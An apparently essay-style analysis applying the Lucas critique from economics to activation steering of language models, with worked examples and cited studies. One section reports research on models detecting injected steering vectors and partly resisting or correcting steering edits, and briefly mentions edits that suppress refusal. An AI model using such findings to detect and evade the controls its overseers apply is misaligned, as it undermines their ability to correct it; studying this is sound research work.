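$$c_t = k(1-\beta)\,y_t + k\beta(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\lambda^j y_{t-j} + u_t$$

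The number $\beta$ measures how much households value future income relative to present income, and $\lambda$ sets how far back they look. An economist could fit this equation and find that it works well year after year.

Suppose $k = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and the government announces a permanent supplement of 100 dollars a year. Households immediately spend 90 dollars more. The fitted equation responds only as the supplement builds up in the income history, so it predicts an increase of about 47 dollars in the first year, 69 in the second, and eventually 90. But if the supplement grows by 3% a year, the prediction settles at about 42% of the true effect.

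### Temporary tax credits and permanent inflation

These errors go in different directions, so economists can't fix them with a standard correction. The consumption line predicts too large a response to a temporary payment, but Lucas found that the usual method predicted too small a response of business investment to a temporary measure.

The measure was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits on the implicit assumption that firms expect any change in tax to be permanent. But governments often use investment credits to get firms to bring purchases forward during a slump, which works best if the firms expect the credit to end. Let $q$ be the chance that a credit appears next year if there is none now, and $p$ the chance that an existing credit continues. With a cost of capital $r$ and a depreciation rate $\delta$,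 the increase in investment when the credit starts is proportional to

$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)$$

A credit that almost never appears but lasts forever once it does has $q = 0$ and $p = 1$. At the rates Lucas used, $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$, this gives 0.29. A credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one has $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0$, which gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms adjust slowly, but thought the true stimulus could still be several times the standard estimate.

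His inflation example applies the same reasoning to the original dispute. Each seller sees the price of its own product but can't immediately tell whether a rise reflects stronger demand for that product or a general rise in prices. Unexpected inflation therefore fools sellers into producing more. Expected inflation doesn't. If $\pi$ is the average inflation rate that everyone has come to expect, then

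$$\text{output gap} = s\,b\,(\text{inflation} - \pi)$$

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The parameter $b$ is how strongly sellers respond to what they believe is a change in their own relative price, and $s$ is the share of unexpected price variation that actually comes from relative prices.

Suppose $s\,b = 0.5$ and average inflation is 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to such years finds that the output gap equals half the inflation rate minus one, and would predict that 6% inflation keeps output 2% above trend. But once a government holds inflation at 6%, sellers expect 6%, and the gap returns to zero. If the new policy also makes the general price level more erratic, sellers learn that a rise in their own price usually reflects a rise in all prices, so $s$ falls and the slope of the line changes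 along with its intercept.

Lucas saw this happening as he wrote. He noted that the fitted Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of early 1970s inflation but missed the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

### What economists could do instead

Lucas didn't conclude that policy evaluation was hopeless. He proposed describing a policy as a rule with parameters $\gamma$, and letting people's behaviour depend on that rule:

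$$x_t = G(y_t, \gamma, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\gamma), e_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is a random disturbance to policy. The economist's job is then to estimate the function $\theta(\gamma)$. The consumption example shows what this involves. Someone who knows that $k = 0.9$ and that permanent income has a variance of 4 can write the slope as $3.6/(4 + V)$, where $V$ is the transitory variance that a policy would produce. Setting $V = 4$ gives the correct answer of 0.45 before the policy has even started.

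This only works if people understand the new rule. When a government acts without any announced pattern, people learn about the change slowly and in ways that are hard to predict. The economist Franklin Fisher had objected that a government might fool people for a while, so their expectations might not always adjust. Lucas agreed, but replied that this was no reason to trust the old equation. If people misunderstand a policy, we can't use an equation fitted under other conditions to predict how they'll respond.

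### Autonomous relationships

Others had identified the problem before Lucas made economists take it seriously, and his paper credits several of them. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch distinguished relationships that merely hold in the data from those he called autonomous, which would still hold if other parts of the economy changed. Autonomy is a matter of degree, since a relationship can hold under some changes and not others.

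His compatriot Trygve Haavelmo gave the best-known illustration in 1944. By driving a car on a flat, dry road, we could measure precisely how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. We could then use that relationship to drive at a chosen speed on the same road. But we would learn nothing about how the car works, and the relationship would fail as soon as some part of the engine changed. The laws governing the engine's parts are more autonomous than the relationship between pedal and speed.

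Neither example requires anyone in the car to have expectations. Lucas gave expectations as the reason economic relationships have little autonomy, but a relationship can lack autonomy for other reasons.

In 1953 Jacob Marschak asked when a decision-maker needs to know the underlying structure, using the example of a firm that pays tax on its product. Suppose the firm can sell $q$ units at a price of $10 - q$, each unit costs 2 to make, and the tax is 2 per unit. Its profit is $6q - q^2$, which is highest at $q = 3$. The firm could find the best quantity by trying different ones, without knowing its demand and costs separately. As long as the tax stays at 2, it doesn't need to know more. If the tax rises to 4, profit becomes $4q - q^2$ and the best quantity is 2. The old profit curve doesn't show this, but a firm that knows its demand and costs can work it out.

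So how much structure we need depends on which changes we expect. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) draws on Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 point that a model is structural only relative to a class of changes, and that this class is smaller when the model assumes less about the economy's structure. Even $k$ in the consumption example may not be structural for every policy. It stayed the same when transitory income became more variable, but a policy that changed interest rates could change how much households want to save.

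### Testing for the problem

The critique has a testable consequence. If a fitted relationship depends on policy, it should shift when policy shifts.

Suppose we want to explain a variable $y$, such as consumption, using another variable $z$, such as income. We can split the description of the data in two. A conditional model with parameters $\phi_1$ describes how $y$ depends on $z$, and a marginal model with parameters $\phi_2$ describes how $z$ itself behaves. A policy change usually alters $\phi_2$. The conditional model is safe to use across such changes if

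$$\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial \phi_2'} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \phi_2 \text{ in a stated class of changes}$$

In words, changing how $z$ behaves does not change the relationship between $y$ and $z$. *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2010) defines $z$ as super exogenous if this invariance holds and we can learn the parameters we care about from the conditional model alone. No relationship can be invariant to all possible changes, so the definition has to specify a class of changes.

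Income isn't super exogenous in the consumption example. Raising the variance of transitory income changed the slope from 0.72 to 0.45, so the slope isn't invariant. If we want to know $k$, the additional requirement fails too, because the regression gives 0.72 when the value in the households' actual rule is 0.9.

To run the test, an economist looks for dates at which the behaviour of $z$ changed, then checks whether the relationship between $y$ and $z$ changed at the same dates. Hendry and Santos automate the search by giving every observation its own indicator variable, adding these to the marginal model in batches and keeping the significant ones. They then add those indicators to the conditional model and reject super exogeneity if the indicators are significant there too. If the behaviour of $z$ never changed during the sample, the test cannot show whether the relationship would survive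 such a change.

### Two decades of missing evidence

When economists ran tests like this, they usually found no problem. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them for the critique. They also tested UK money demand for super exogeneity and counted the result as a refutation of the critique, along with similar results from many other studies.

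David Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, gave a reason why the critique might not matter much. When conditions shift unpredictably, nobody knows enough to form the ideal expectations that the theory assumes. Sensible people might instead use a simple, robust rule, such as predicting that next year's inflation will equal this year's. A new policy would change their predictions but not the rule. In the consumption example, households would keep the same $\lambda$ however erratic their incomes became, so the fitted equation with past incomes would still hold after the change in variance. How much the critique matters therefore depends largely on whether people change how they forecast.

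The other side argued that the tests couldn't detect the effect the critique describes. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy in which that effect was quantitatively important, and found that the super exogeneity test failed to detect it in small samples. Economic samples are small, since 25 years of quarterly data give only 100 observations. *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, also by Lindé, changed the central bank's rule in another simulated economy and found considerable instability in a typical model that relies on past data alone.

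The consumption example helps explain why such changes can be hard to see. Suppose average income is 50, so average consumption is 45. The old and new lines both pass through that point but have different slopes. Someone who used the old line to forecast average consumption would see no error after the policy change.

Hendry simulated 120 observations from a small model economy and, halfway through, reversed the signs of three of its four coefficients while keeping the long-run averages the same. Tests for a break detected the change less than a quarter of the time. When Hendry and Santos instead changed only the intercepts in a similar economy, which moved the long-run averages, the tests detected the change almost every time.

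Hendry took this as evidence that visible forecasting failures come from shifts in averages and have little to do with the critique. But he acknowledged that the coefficients whose changes are hard to detect are the ones that matter for policy. If a test usually misses the reversal of most coefficients in an economy, passing it is weak evidence that the coefficients stayed the same.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that a policy change can also alter the amount of unexplained variation around the fitted relationship. Standard tests assume that this variation is equally large before and after the break, so they can miss a change in the slope. In the consumption example, if we ignore the random term $u$, the variance around the line rises from 0.65 to 1.62 when the slope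 falls.

To check how much this matters, Lubik and Surico simulated an economy in which the central bank starts responding much more strongly to inflation, modelled on the change in American policy around 1980. Tests that assumed equal variances often missed the resulting breaks, but tests that allowed for unequal variances found robust evidence of them. The results for actual US data changed in the same way.

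The main simulation is a favourable case for Lucas's argument because it moves the economy from a condition in which several outcomes are consistent with people's expectations to one in which only one is. Most policies produce a less drastic change, although some other simulations did not include such a switch. Simulated economies in which people respond as Lucas assumed can show that his effect might go undetected, but they can't show that real people respond that way. The result for US data is therefore more important. I would not put much weight on the earlier failures to find breaks.

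### Interventions too small to change behaviour

The breaks may also be missing because many policy changes are too small for anyone to react to. Leeper and Zha studied a simulated economy in which the central bank switches at random between a regime of slow money growth and one of fast growth. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from how fast money has been growing. An unusual policy action can then have two effects. The direct effect is what a model fitted under the current regime would predict. The expectations effect arises if people start to believe that the regime has changed, and it is the only one the Lucas critique concerns.

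To judge whether an action is likely to change beliefs, Leeper and Zha compare its direct effect with the usual variation in such effects:

$$\text{modesty statistic} = \frac{\sum_{s} C_s\,\varepsilon_{T+K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s} C_s^2}}$$

$T$ is the date the intervention starts, $K$ is the number of months covered, $\varepsilon$ is each month's policy surprise in units of its normal size, and $C_s$ is the effect of a one-unit surprise $s$ months later. They call an intervention modest if the statistic stays well below 2 in absolute value.

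The table shows effects after four years, in the same units as the statistic. The first three rows use regimes with average money growth of about 3% and 13% a year. The last row uses averages of 6.4% and 9.4%, loosely based on American data.

| Intervention | Direct effect on prices | Direct effect on output | Expectations effect on prices | Expectations effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of a normal surprise, every month for 48 months | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.50 |
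| Eight times a normal surprise, for 4 months | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| One-third of a normal surprise, every month for 48 months | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| Two-thirds for 48 months, regimes closer together | 4.54 | 3.32 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

The first two interventions have the same total size, 32 normal surprises, but only the small, persistent one causes lasting errors in the fitted model's predictions. The model predicts that it will raise output by nearly 4%, but the true effect is close to zero because people gradually conclude that the regime has changed. During the short burst, people reach this conclusion almost immediately, but they change their minds once it stops.

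Persistence matters because surprises in the same direction add up, while ordinary ones partly cancel. If every surprise had the same lasting effect, 48 ordinary ones would typically add up to about $\sqrt{48}$, or 7, in either direction. A total of 32 is 4.6 times that, which makes the sequence look unusual even though no single month does. This ratio is close to the figure of 4.53 for prices in the table.

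The last row shows that the fitted model's predictions can remain accurate even when the statistic is large, because beliefs hardly move when the regimes are similar. The statistic can also be small when predictions fail, for instance if people already doubt that the current regime will last. With those limits, Leeper and Zha applied it to American data and concluded that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but still large enough to matter for the economy.

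Recent work still recognizes this limit. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, warns that predictions based on a series of surprises are least credible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, faced this problem when they calculated the best path for American interest rates in 2006 and 2007. That path would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that people would have kept being surprised.

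### Predicting a new rule from old data

The effects of larger policy changes may still be predictable if we can assume a more limited kind of invariance. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) assume that households and firms care about the current and expected future path of interest rates, but not about why rates follow that path. Under this assumption, they respond the same way to an expected rate rise next year whether it comes from the central bank's usual rule or from an announced exception to it. McKay and Wolf also assume that the economy is linear, so doubling a policy action doubles its effects.

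Under these assumptions, an economist can imitate a new rule by combining exceptions to the old one. Suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 4 points this year and 2 points next year, and the central bank's rule is to raise interest rates by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Rates then rise by 6 points this year and 3 next year. The economist wants to know what would happen if the rule were 2 points for each point of inflation.

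Suppose past data show that an extra one-point rise this year lowers this year's inflation by 0.5 points. An extra one-point rise next year, announced now, lowers inflation by 0.25 points this year and 0.5 next year. The combination of exceptions that makes rates rise by exactly twice as much as inflation in both years is an extra 0.875 points this year and an announced extra 0.5 points next year. Rates then rise by 6.875 and 3.5 points, and inflation by about 3.44 and 1.75. Households and firms face the same path of rates as they would under the new rule, so by assumption they behave the same way, and we can predict the outcome without knowing how they make their decisions.

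The announcement is essential. An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha uses a new surprise each year. In this example, rates would rise by an extra 1 point this year and then, unexpectedly, by another 0.5 points next year. Inflation this year would be 3.5 points higher instead of 3.44, because nobody would expect next year's increase. The difference is small here, but it can grow when decisions depend on policy many years ahead.

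In principle, the method requires estimates of the effects of policy announcements about every future date, but economists have good estimates for only a few kinds. McKay and Wolf therefore look for the combination of known policy shocks that comes closest to the new rule. Using only two shocks, a fairly brief change in interest rates and a more gradual one, they closely approximated several alternative rules for responding to an investment shock, but not a rule that holds interest rates constant.

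Their invariance assumption holds in many of the models that economists use to study business cycles. It fails when people use policy to infer something they can't observe, because a new rule changes what they can infer from a given rate rise. Lucas's sellers face this kind of problem because they have to work out the general price level from their own prices. The linearity assumption also makes the method poorly suited to policies that change the economy's long-run state, such as a higher inflation target. The method therefore can't settle the original dispute about permanently higher inflation.

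## Does the economic argument apply to a language model with fixed weights?

The economic argument applies in part. A rule fitted in one setting can fail in another even if the system behind it hasn't changed, in language models as well as economies. But Lucas attributed the failure to people noticing a new policy and changing their plans. No experiment so far has clearly shown a model with frozen weights doing this, and such a model might seem unable to.

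### Matching the parts

In the consumption example, the households' spending rule was the structural relationship and the slope of the fitted line was the reduced form. In PSR, the prompt's full effect, $\Delta_i$, corresponds to the spending rule, and the network computes it from the whole context. The fitted strength rule, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A \cdot w + b)$, corresponds to the slope and predicts the size of the effect from the current activation alone.

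A policy change is then anything that changes how the activation relates to the prompt's effect. A new context can do this. For example, in a longer conversation the prompt may receive a smaller share of attention while the reading $A \cdot w$ stays about the same.

The edit itself can also change the readings. All-layer PSR reads the activation at each layer after editing the layers below, so raising the overall strength $\alpha$ changes the readings as well as the pushes. Suppose two layers would each have a reading of 1 without the edit, the first layer's push is $0.8\alpha$, and each unit of that push raises the second layer's reading by 0.5. The second reading is then 1.4 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.8 at $\alpha = 2$. The second push is proportional to $\alpha$ times the reading, so doubling $\alpha$ multiplies it by about 2.6. Training covers this feedback only for the values of $\alpha$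 it uses, about 0.5 to 1 for the persona edits.

### A strength rule that stops fitting

A constructed example shows how much a changed context can matter. Suppose a prompt pushes each token in the right direction with strength $q$, which has mean zero and variance 1 across tokens. (Negative strengths push the other way, so the example leaves out PSR's ReLU.) The edit can't read $q$ directly. It reads $s = q + n$, where $n$ is unrelated variation, perhaps from the topic, with mean zero and variance $V$. It then pushes with strength $\beta s$, and its mean squared error as a copy of the prompt is

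$$E\left[(q - \beta s)^2\right] = (1-\beta)^2 + \beta^2 V$$

If $V = 0.25$ in the fitting data, the best coefficient is $\beta = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ and the error is $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$. Without the edit, the error is 1, so the edit reproduces most of the prompt's effect. The arithmetic is the same as in the consumption example, where permanent income also had four times the variance of transitory income.

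Now suppose the model is in a conversation that covers more topics, and $V$ rises to 1. The prompt has the same effect as before, but the old rule's error rises to 0.68.

| Variance of $n$ | Error of the old rule ($\beta = 0.8$) | Best coefficient | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

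Above a variance of 1.5, the edit imitates the prompt worse than making no edit would. Refitting would prevent that, because the best coefficient shrinks as the reading gets noisier, but it wouldn't bring the error back to 0.20. When $V = 1$, replacing the outdated coefficient would only lower the error from 0.68 to 0.50, because the noisier reading contains less information about $q$.

The old rule can also fail because the prompt gets weaker. If a long conversation reduces the variance of $q$ to 0.1 while $V$ stays at 0.25, the error is about 0.16 with the edit, compared with 0.10 without it.

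### What stays the same in a frozen network

Given the same context and the same edit, a frozen network computes the same probabilities every time, however many people have steered it before. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) explains that a causal model carries over to any environment that leaves its mechanisms intact. Neuroscientists have to assume that a mechanism is the same from one brain to the next, but a frozen network requires no such assumption because its mechanisms are the layers themselves. The whole network computes a prompt's effect correctly in every context, and only a short summary of it, such as a PSR edit, can fail.

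The contrast with people is smaller than it seems, because Lucas also held fixed the function $\theta(\gamma)$ that describes how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule $\gamma$. The old equations failed because they left out $\gamma$. A steering edit can fail for the same reason, since it leaves out most of the context.

Even in economics, a fitted relationship can change without anyone behaving differently. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) discusses work by McLeay and Tenreyro, who argue that the measured slope of the Phillips curve changed because central banks changed their rule. A central bank that offsets most swings in demand removes the variation a regression needs to trace the curve, though the curve can still exist. This example and Haavelmo's car are both closer to the steering case than Lucas's inflation example is.

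Steering is also much easier to test than economic policy. Nobody can rerun 1974 with another monetary policy, but anyone with an open model can run both the real prompt and the edit in any context they can write down, then compare the effects. They can't write down every context in advance, so this doesn't guarantee that the edit will keep working, but it makes many failures easy to find.

### Retraining changes the structure

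This invariance ends when the weights change. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) had to deal with this in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* because they fit a steering vector to a model that is still learning. Their method gives the model maths questions with and without the first half of a worked solution as a hint. It then trains the vector to make answers like the hinted ones more likely when the hint is missing.

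Each step also updates the weights on these answers, so Le and colleagues refit the vector every time. They do this before changing the weights, because a vector fitted afterwards would be based on answers from an older version of the model. They also skip the final weight update so that the last vector matches the last model.

An edit can even stay in place while its effect disappears. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026) built steering edits into the weights of five models, then trained the models further on ordinary data. In SOLAR-10.7B, an edit that shortened answers cut their average length from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, but further training on example responses brought the average back up to 128.2. The same training preserved the edit's full effect in three Llama models but only 29% of it in Qwen3-14B. Edits that suppressed refusal also lost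 much of their effect.

Across all runs, training reversed an average of just 0.4% of the edit, measured along the steering direction. The behaviour came back because other parts of the network changed. Checking that an edit is still present therefore doesn't show that it still works. This is even clearer for a steering vector stored outside the model, because retraining doesn't change the vector at all.

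### A steered model reads its own text

Heyman and Vandeputte trained their persona edits on responses from the prompted model, but when the edits are used, the edited model writes the response. A small mistake can lead to text that the prompted model wouldn't have written. The edit may be less accurate on such text, which makes more mistakes likely. So conditions can move away from those in training during a single response, even if the user's question looks like the training questions.

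Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions, call this compounding error. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of drifting towards the kerb, so a car trained on them doesn't learn how to steer back.

Suppose that at each token an edited model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the kind of text it was fitted on, and that it never returns. Over 500 tokens, an average of 107 would fall outside that kind of text, compared with 0.5 if each departure lasted only one token. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens would more than triple the average, from 107 to 368.

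This is the pessimistic case. If the model also has a 5% chance of getting back on course at each token, the average over 500 tokens falls to about nine, so the damage from small errors depends heavily on how likely the model is to recover.

Experiments show that the text already written changes how well a fixed edit works. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards topics unrelated to the user's question and had another model score how relevant its answers were. Steered answers written from scratch scored 8.7. When the model continued an on-topic opening written without steering, the same edit pulled it off topic much less, and the continuation scored 30.4.

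Heyman and Vandeputte used only text from the prompted model to measure how closely PSR copies the prompt, so we don't know how quickly its errors build up. The usual remedy in imitation learning is to let the learner act, then record what the expert would have done in the situations the learner reached. This should be straightforward with PSR. A researcher could let the edited model write, run the real prompt over that text, and add the differences in activations to the training data.

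### Whether models notice or resist steering

To adapt to steering the way Lucas expected people to adapt to policy, a model would have to detect the edit, treat it as lasting, and act differently as a result.

The economic argument could still apply to a model with fixed weights. The model could infer from its own strange output that someone is steering it, and plan the rest of its answer accordingly. Its weights would stay the same, just as Lucas's households can change their behavior when they learn about a new tax without changing their preferences.

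Later layers partly correct an edit, as they did with single-layer PSR, but this can happen without detection or planning. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, suggest that the process is passive and compare it to a dead trout, whose body can swim upstream in turbulent water. When they replaced real activations with artificial ones, the layers processed them differently at first, but after several more layers the artificial activations behaved much like natural ones. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports something similar in models that produce text by gradually removing noise, although they correct extreme edits less completely.

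Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide better evidence that correction need not be adaptation. When researchers delete part of a model, other parts often seem to step in and do its job. Ahmad and colleagues studied this in four models that judged statements true or false. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict, changed the signal from those neurons in steps, and measured how much each of 81 later components helped the model reach the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution varied with the signal along a straight line:

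$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the neurons carry the signal for the opposite answer. The other two numbers are fixed for each component.

Suppose $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$. The component normally contributes −1, which counts against the right answer, and it contributes +1 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, though the change looks like compensation for the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three signal strengths and predicted the contributions at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. They could also partly predict each line's slope from the weights alone. The straight lines hold only for signals in the natural range, so a very strong edit might produce a response they don't capture.

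Some models can be trained to detect an edit. In the standard test, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits to Lindsey, researchers inject a vector for a concept and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found detection rates of 0 to 8% in seven open models before this training. After training on 500 concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and gave no false alarms.

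Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive a formula for how detectable an edit should be:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations normally vary. An edit is easy to detect if it is large compared with the natural variation in its direction. This is close to Leeper and Zha's modesty statistic, which compares a policy's effect with the usual variation in such effects. Their trained version of Gemma-2-9B detected almost nothing at strengths below 1 and more than 90% of injections at strength 2. It learned to recognise only certain directions, though. When they made the vectors by another method that gave quite different directions, detection fell to between 1 and 9%.

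There is no sign that detecting the edits helped the models resist them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and steering worked more often after the detection training in all five. In Gemma-2-9B, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%. Part of the reason is that models without the training often wrote gibberish under strong steering, which didn't count as giving the wrong answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suspect that the fine-tuning itself made the models less robust.

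McKenzie and colleagues come closest to showing adaptation. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It started writing about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and went back to probability while the steering was still active. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered responses.

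But the model doesn't have to detect the edit to do this, since reading its own irrelevant text can be enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model with steering switched off, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. Steering also made restarts less successful.

After a restart, the steered text scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for continuations of an ordinary on-topic opening. The researchers couldn't fully explain the difference. The wording of the correction might be unusually helpful, or some internal process might be counteracting the edit. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these explanations. It injects concepts only into earlier processing, and the model writes nothing while the edit is active, so it can't detect the edit by reading steered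 text.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect than anything the model did unprompted. When McKenzie and colleagues instructed the model to get back on track after going off topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. An ordinary instruction can therefore make an edit less effective even if the model has no information about the edit.

Resistance to steering could become more common as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), a forum post, describes a small test in which steering made larger Gemma 3 models incoherent before it made them give a false answer about a bird. The post attributes this mostly to stronger and more redundant recall of facts, though a commenter objected that the test used only the simplest kind of steering. The test provides little evidence about whether models notice that they are being steered.

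None of these experiments shows a model expecting further steering and planning around it. But they mostly used models from 2024, which are much weaker than today's best, and McKenzie and colleagues saw substantial self-correction only in the largest model they tested. I wouldn't assume that current models can't anticipate steering and plan around it.

### Fitted models under new economic rules

If models don't adapt to steering, the main danger is simply that a fitted rule fails in conditions its data didn't cover. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) measures how large such failures can be in simulated economies where the correct answer is known. Each economy is a structural model in which people plan ahead. Xu trained several kinds of model to predict the economy's next state from its current state and the next shock, then changed a policy rule.

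The table gives the errors under the new rule, roughly in standard deviations of the original data. "Old rule" means that the training data came only from the original policy. "Broad" means that the structural model also generated data for other policies and rare shocks, while the total amount of data stayed the same. The transformer is the kind of network that language models use.

| Change of rule | Linear, old rule | Linear, broad | Transformer, old rule | Transformer, broad |
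|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| New carbon tax | 6.69 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Stronger central bank response to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Stronger control of public debt | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
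| Interest rates that respond to the exchange rate | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Stronger inflation response, 230-variable economy | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Under the original rule, the fitted models had errors of only about 0.004 to 0.08. The huge errors occur where the new rule moved the economy into states unlike those in the fitting data. Cheaper entry, for example, raised the number of firms in the model from about 8.7 to 12.4. In the three rows from the inflation response through the exchange rate, the new rule instead narrowed the range of states, and the errors stayed below 0.3. A fitted model's errors can therefore stay limited under a new rule if the rule keeps the system close to the states in the fitting data.

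The very large improvement from broad data doesn't show that a fitted model can handle a rule absent from its training, because that data covered the rules used in the test. Xu also didn't check whether equally broad data from a non-structural source would do as well. All the results are for predictions one step ahead. The benchmark includes a task on how errors build up over many steps, but Xu reports no results for it.

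Knowing part of the structure isn't always enough either. Xu tried a version of the structural model for the government spending economy that replaced its curves with straight lines. On rare, extreme shocks, this version's error was about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a small fitted network.

Broad data is easier to get and more trustworthy in steering than in economics. An economist generating data for an untried policy has to rely on a theory of the economy, which may be wrong. A researcher fitting a PSR edit can run the actual network with the actual prompt in long conversations, in other languages or under conflicting instructions.

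But a simple rule can't fit every condition equally well. In the constructed example, fitting on equal amounts of data with $V = 0.25$ and $V = 1$ gives a coefficient of about 0.62. The error at $V = 1$ falls from 0.68 to 0.53, while the error at $V = 0.25$ rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Broad data also made the transformer worse in the 230-variable economy, which Xu attributes to the network being too small for the task. PSR has only one direction and one strength rule per layer, so it could have the same problem.

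## How has steering performed when conditions changed?

Steering vectors often keep working when the text around a question changes. Results are more mixed when the question's format, the task or the model changes. Even in familiar conditions, a vector that works on average usually pushes many individual answers the wrong way, so a good average in a new situation is weak evidence that the vector will work on any single answer.

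### Changed prompts

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) fitted difference-in-means vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The behaviours ranged from seeking power to being interested in music, and each had its own set of two-option questions. In one test, they fitted the vectors under an ordinary system prompt, then used them with a sentence added to the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In another, they fitted vectors under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and used them when the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

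For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour, $y^+$, to the other answer, $y^-$:

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Raising $m$ by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other one by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues then varied the steering coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average $m$. They call its slope the steerability.

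Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering got weaker on average, especially in Qwen, and much weaker for some behaviours. Rank correlation doesn't measure this loss because it compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect.

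To see how much of the loss came from using an outdated vector, Tan and colleagues compared each vector with one fitted in the new setting:

$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

Here $v_A$ is the vector fitted in setting $A$, and $s(v_A, B)$ is its steerability in setting $B$. If $v_A$ scores 0.6 in $B$ and a vector refitted in $B$ would score 0.8, the ratio is 0.75, so using the old vector loses a quarter of the effect that refitting would achieve. If both vectors score 0.1, the ratio is 1 even though steering barely works in $B$.

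The ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient because people often want steering where the model wouldn't otherwise behave as they like.

### Answers that move the wrong way

Suppose steering raises $m$ by 1 on seven questions and lowers it by 1 on three. The average rises by 0.4, so the vector looks effective, but it has made three answers worse. Tan and colleagues found this kind of variation for every behaviour, even with the prompt unchanged. In several datasets, steering moved answers away from the target on almost half the questions.

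Part of the variation came from the layout of the questions. Some vectors worked much better when the target answer was option B, and others when it was option A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the fitting data between A and B, so balancing doesn't solve the problem. Such a vector could seem to get better or worse in a new situation only because the options appear in a different order.

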